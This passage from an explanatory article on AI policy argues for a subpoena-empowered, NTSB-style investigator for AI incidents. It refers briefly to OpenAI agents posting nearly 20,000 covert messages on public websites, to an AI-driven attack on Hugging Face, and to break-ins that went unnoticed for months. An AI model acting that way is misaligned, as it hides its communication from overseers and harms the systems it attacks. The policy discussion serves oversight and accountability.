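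The next day, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood that gave them much less than this. It left out how training had produced the behavior, so nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the company's planned fixes deal with the cause.

METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and training data is among the information companies guard most closely. METR suggests starting with a narrower inquiry that gives the public the basic facts sooner. An automated search could also return counts and categories without showing investigators the data, which might satisfy some companies, but neither approach would work if a company refused to cooperate.

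In a September 9 letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. It also asked how the company had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. The letter set a deadline of September 24, but a letter from one senator has no legal force.

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create an investigator that companies can't refuse. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can issue subpoenas. A similar body for AI could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in experts such as METR. Airlines also have to preserve wreckage and records. Such a duty for AI companies could have required OpenAI to keep the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack available for investigators to run.

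Developers would probably object that government investigators could expose their secrets and that several agencies might investigate them at once. Common Dreams reports that Arnold and Llerena offer limits in response. Investigations would open only after clearly defined events and cover only those events, the law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority.

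Companies might report fewer AI incidents if any report could lead to a federal investigation. In aviation, US law partly addresses this problem by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Congress could do the same for AI, although people whose systems a model had damaged might reasonably object to losing that evidence.

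The comparison with aviation is imperfect because plane crashes are obvious, whereas some of the 2026 break-ins went unnoticed for months. Even an investigator with subpoena power would have had nothing to investigate until someone found and reported them. The proposal therefore depends on a much broader reporting duty than California's. The FRONTIER Act comes closer because, according to its summary, any loss of control counts as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt.

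The National Transportation Safety Board can recommend that airlines and manufacturers make changes, but it can't order them to. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. Even a rule this mild would be new for AI companies, which don't currently have to answer an outside investigator's recommendations.
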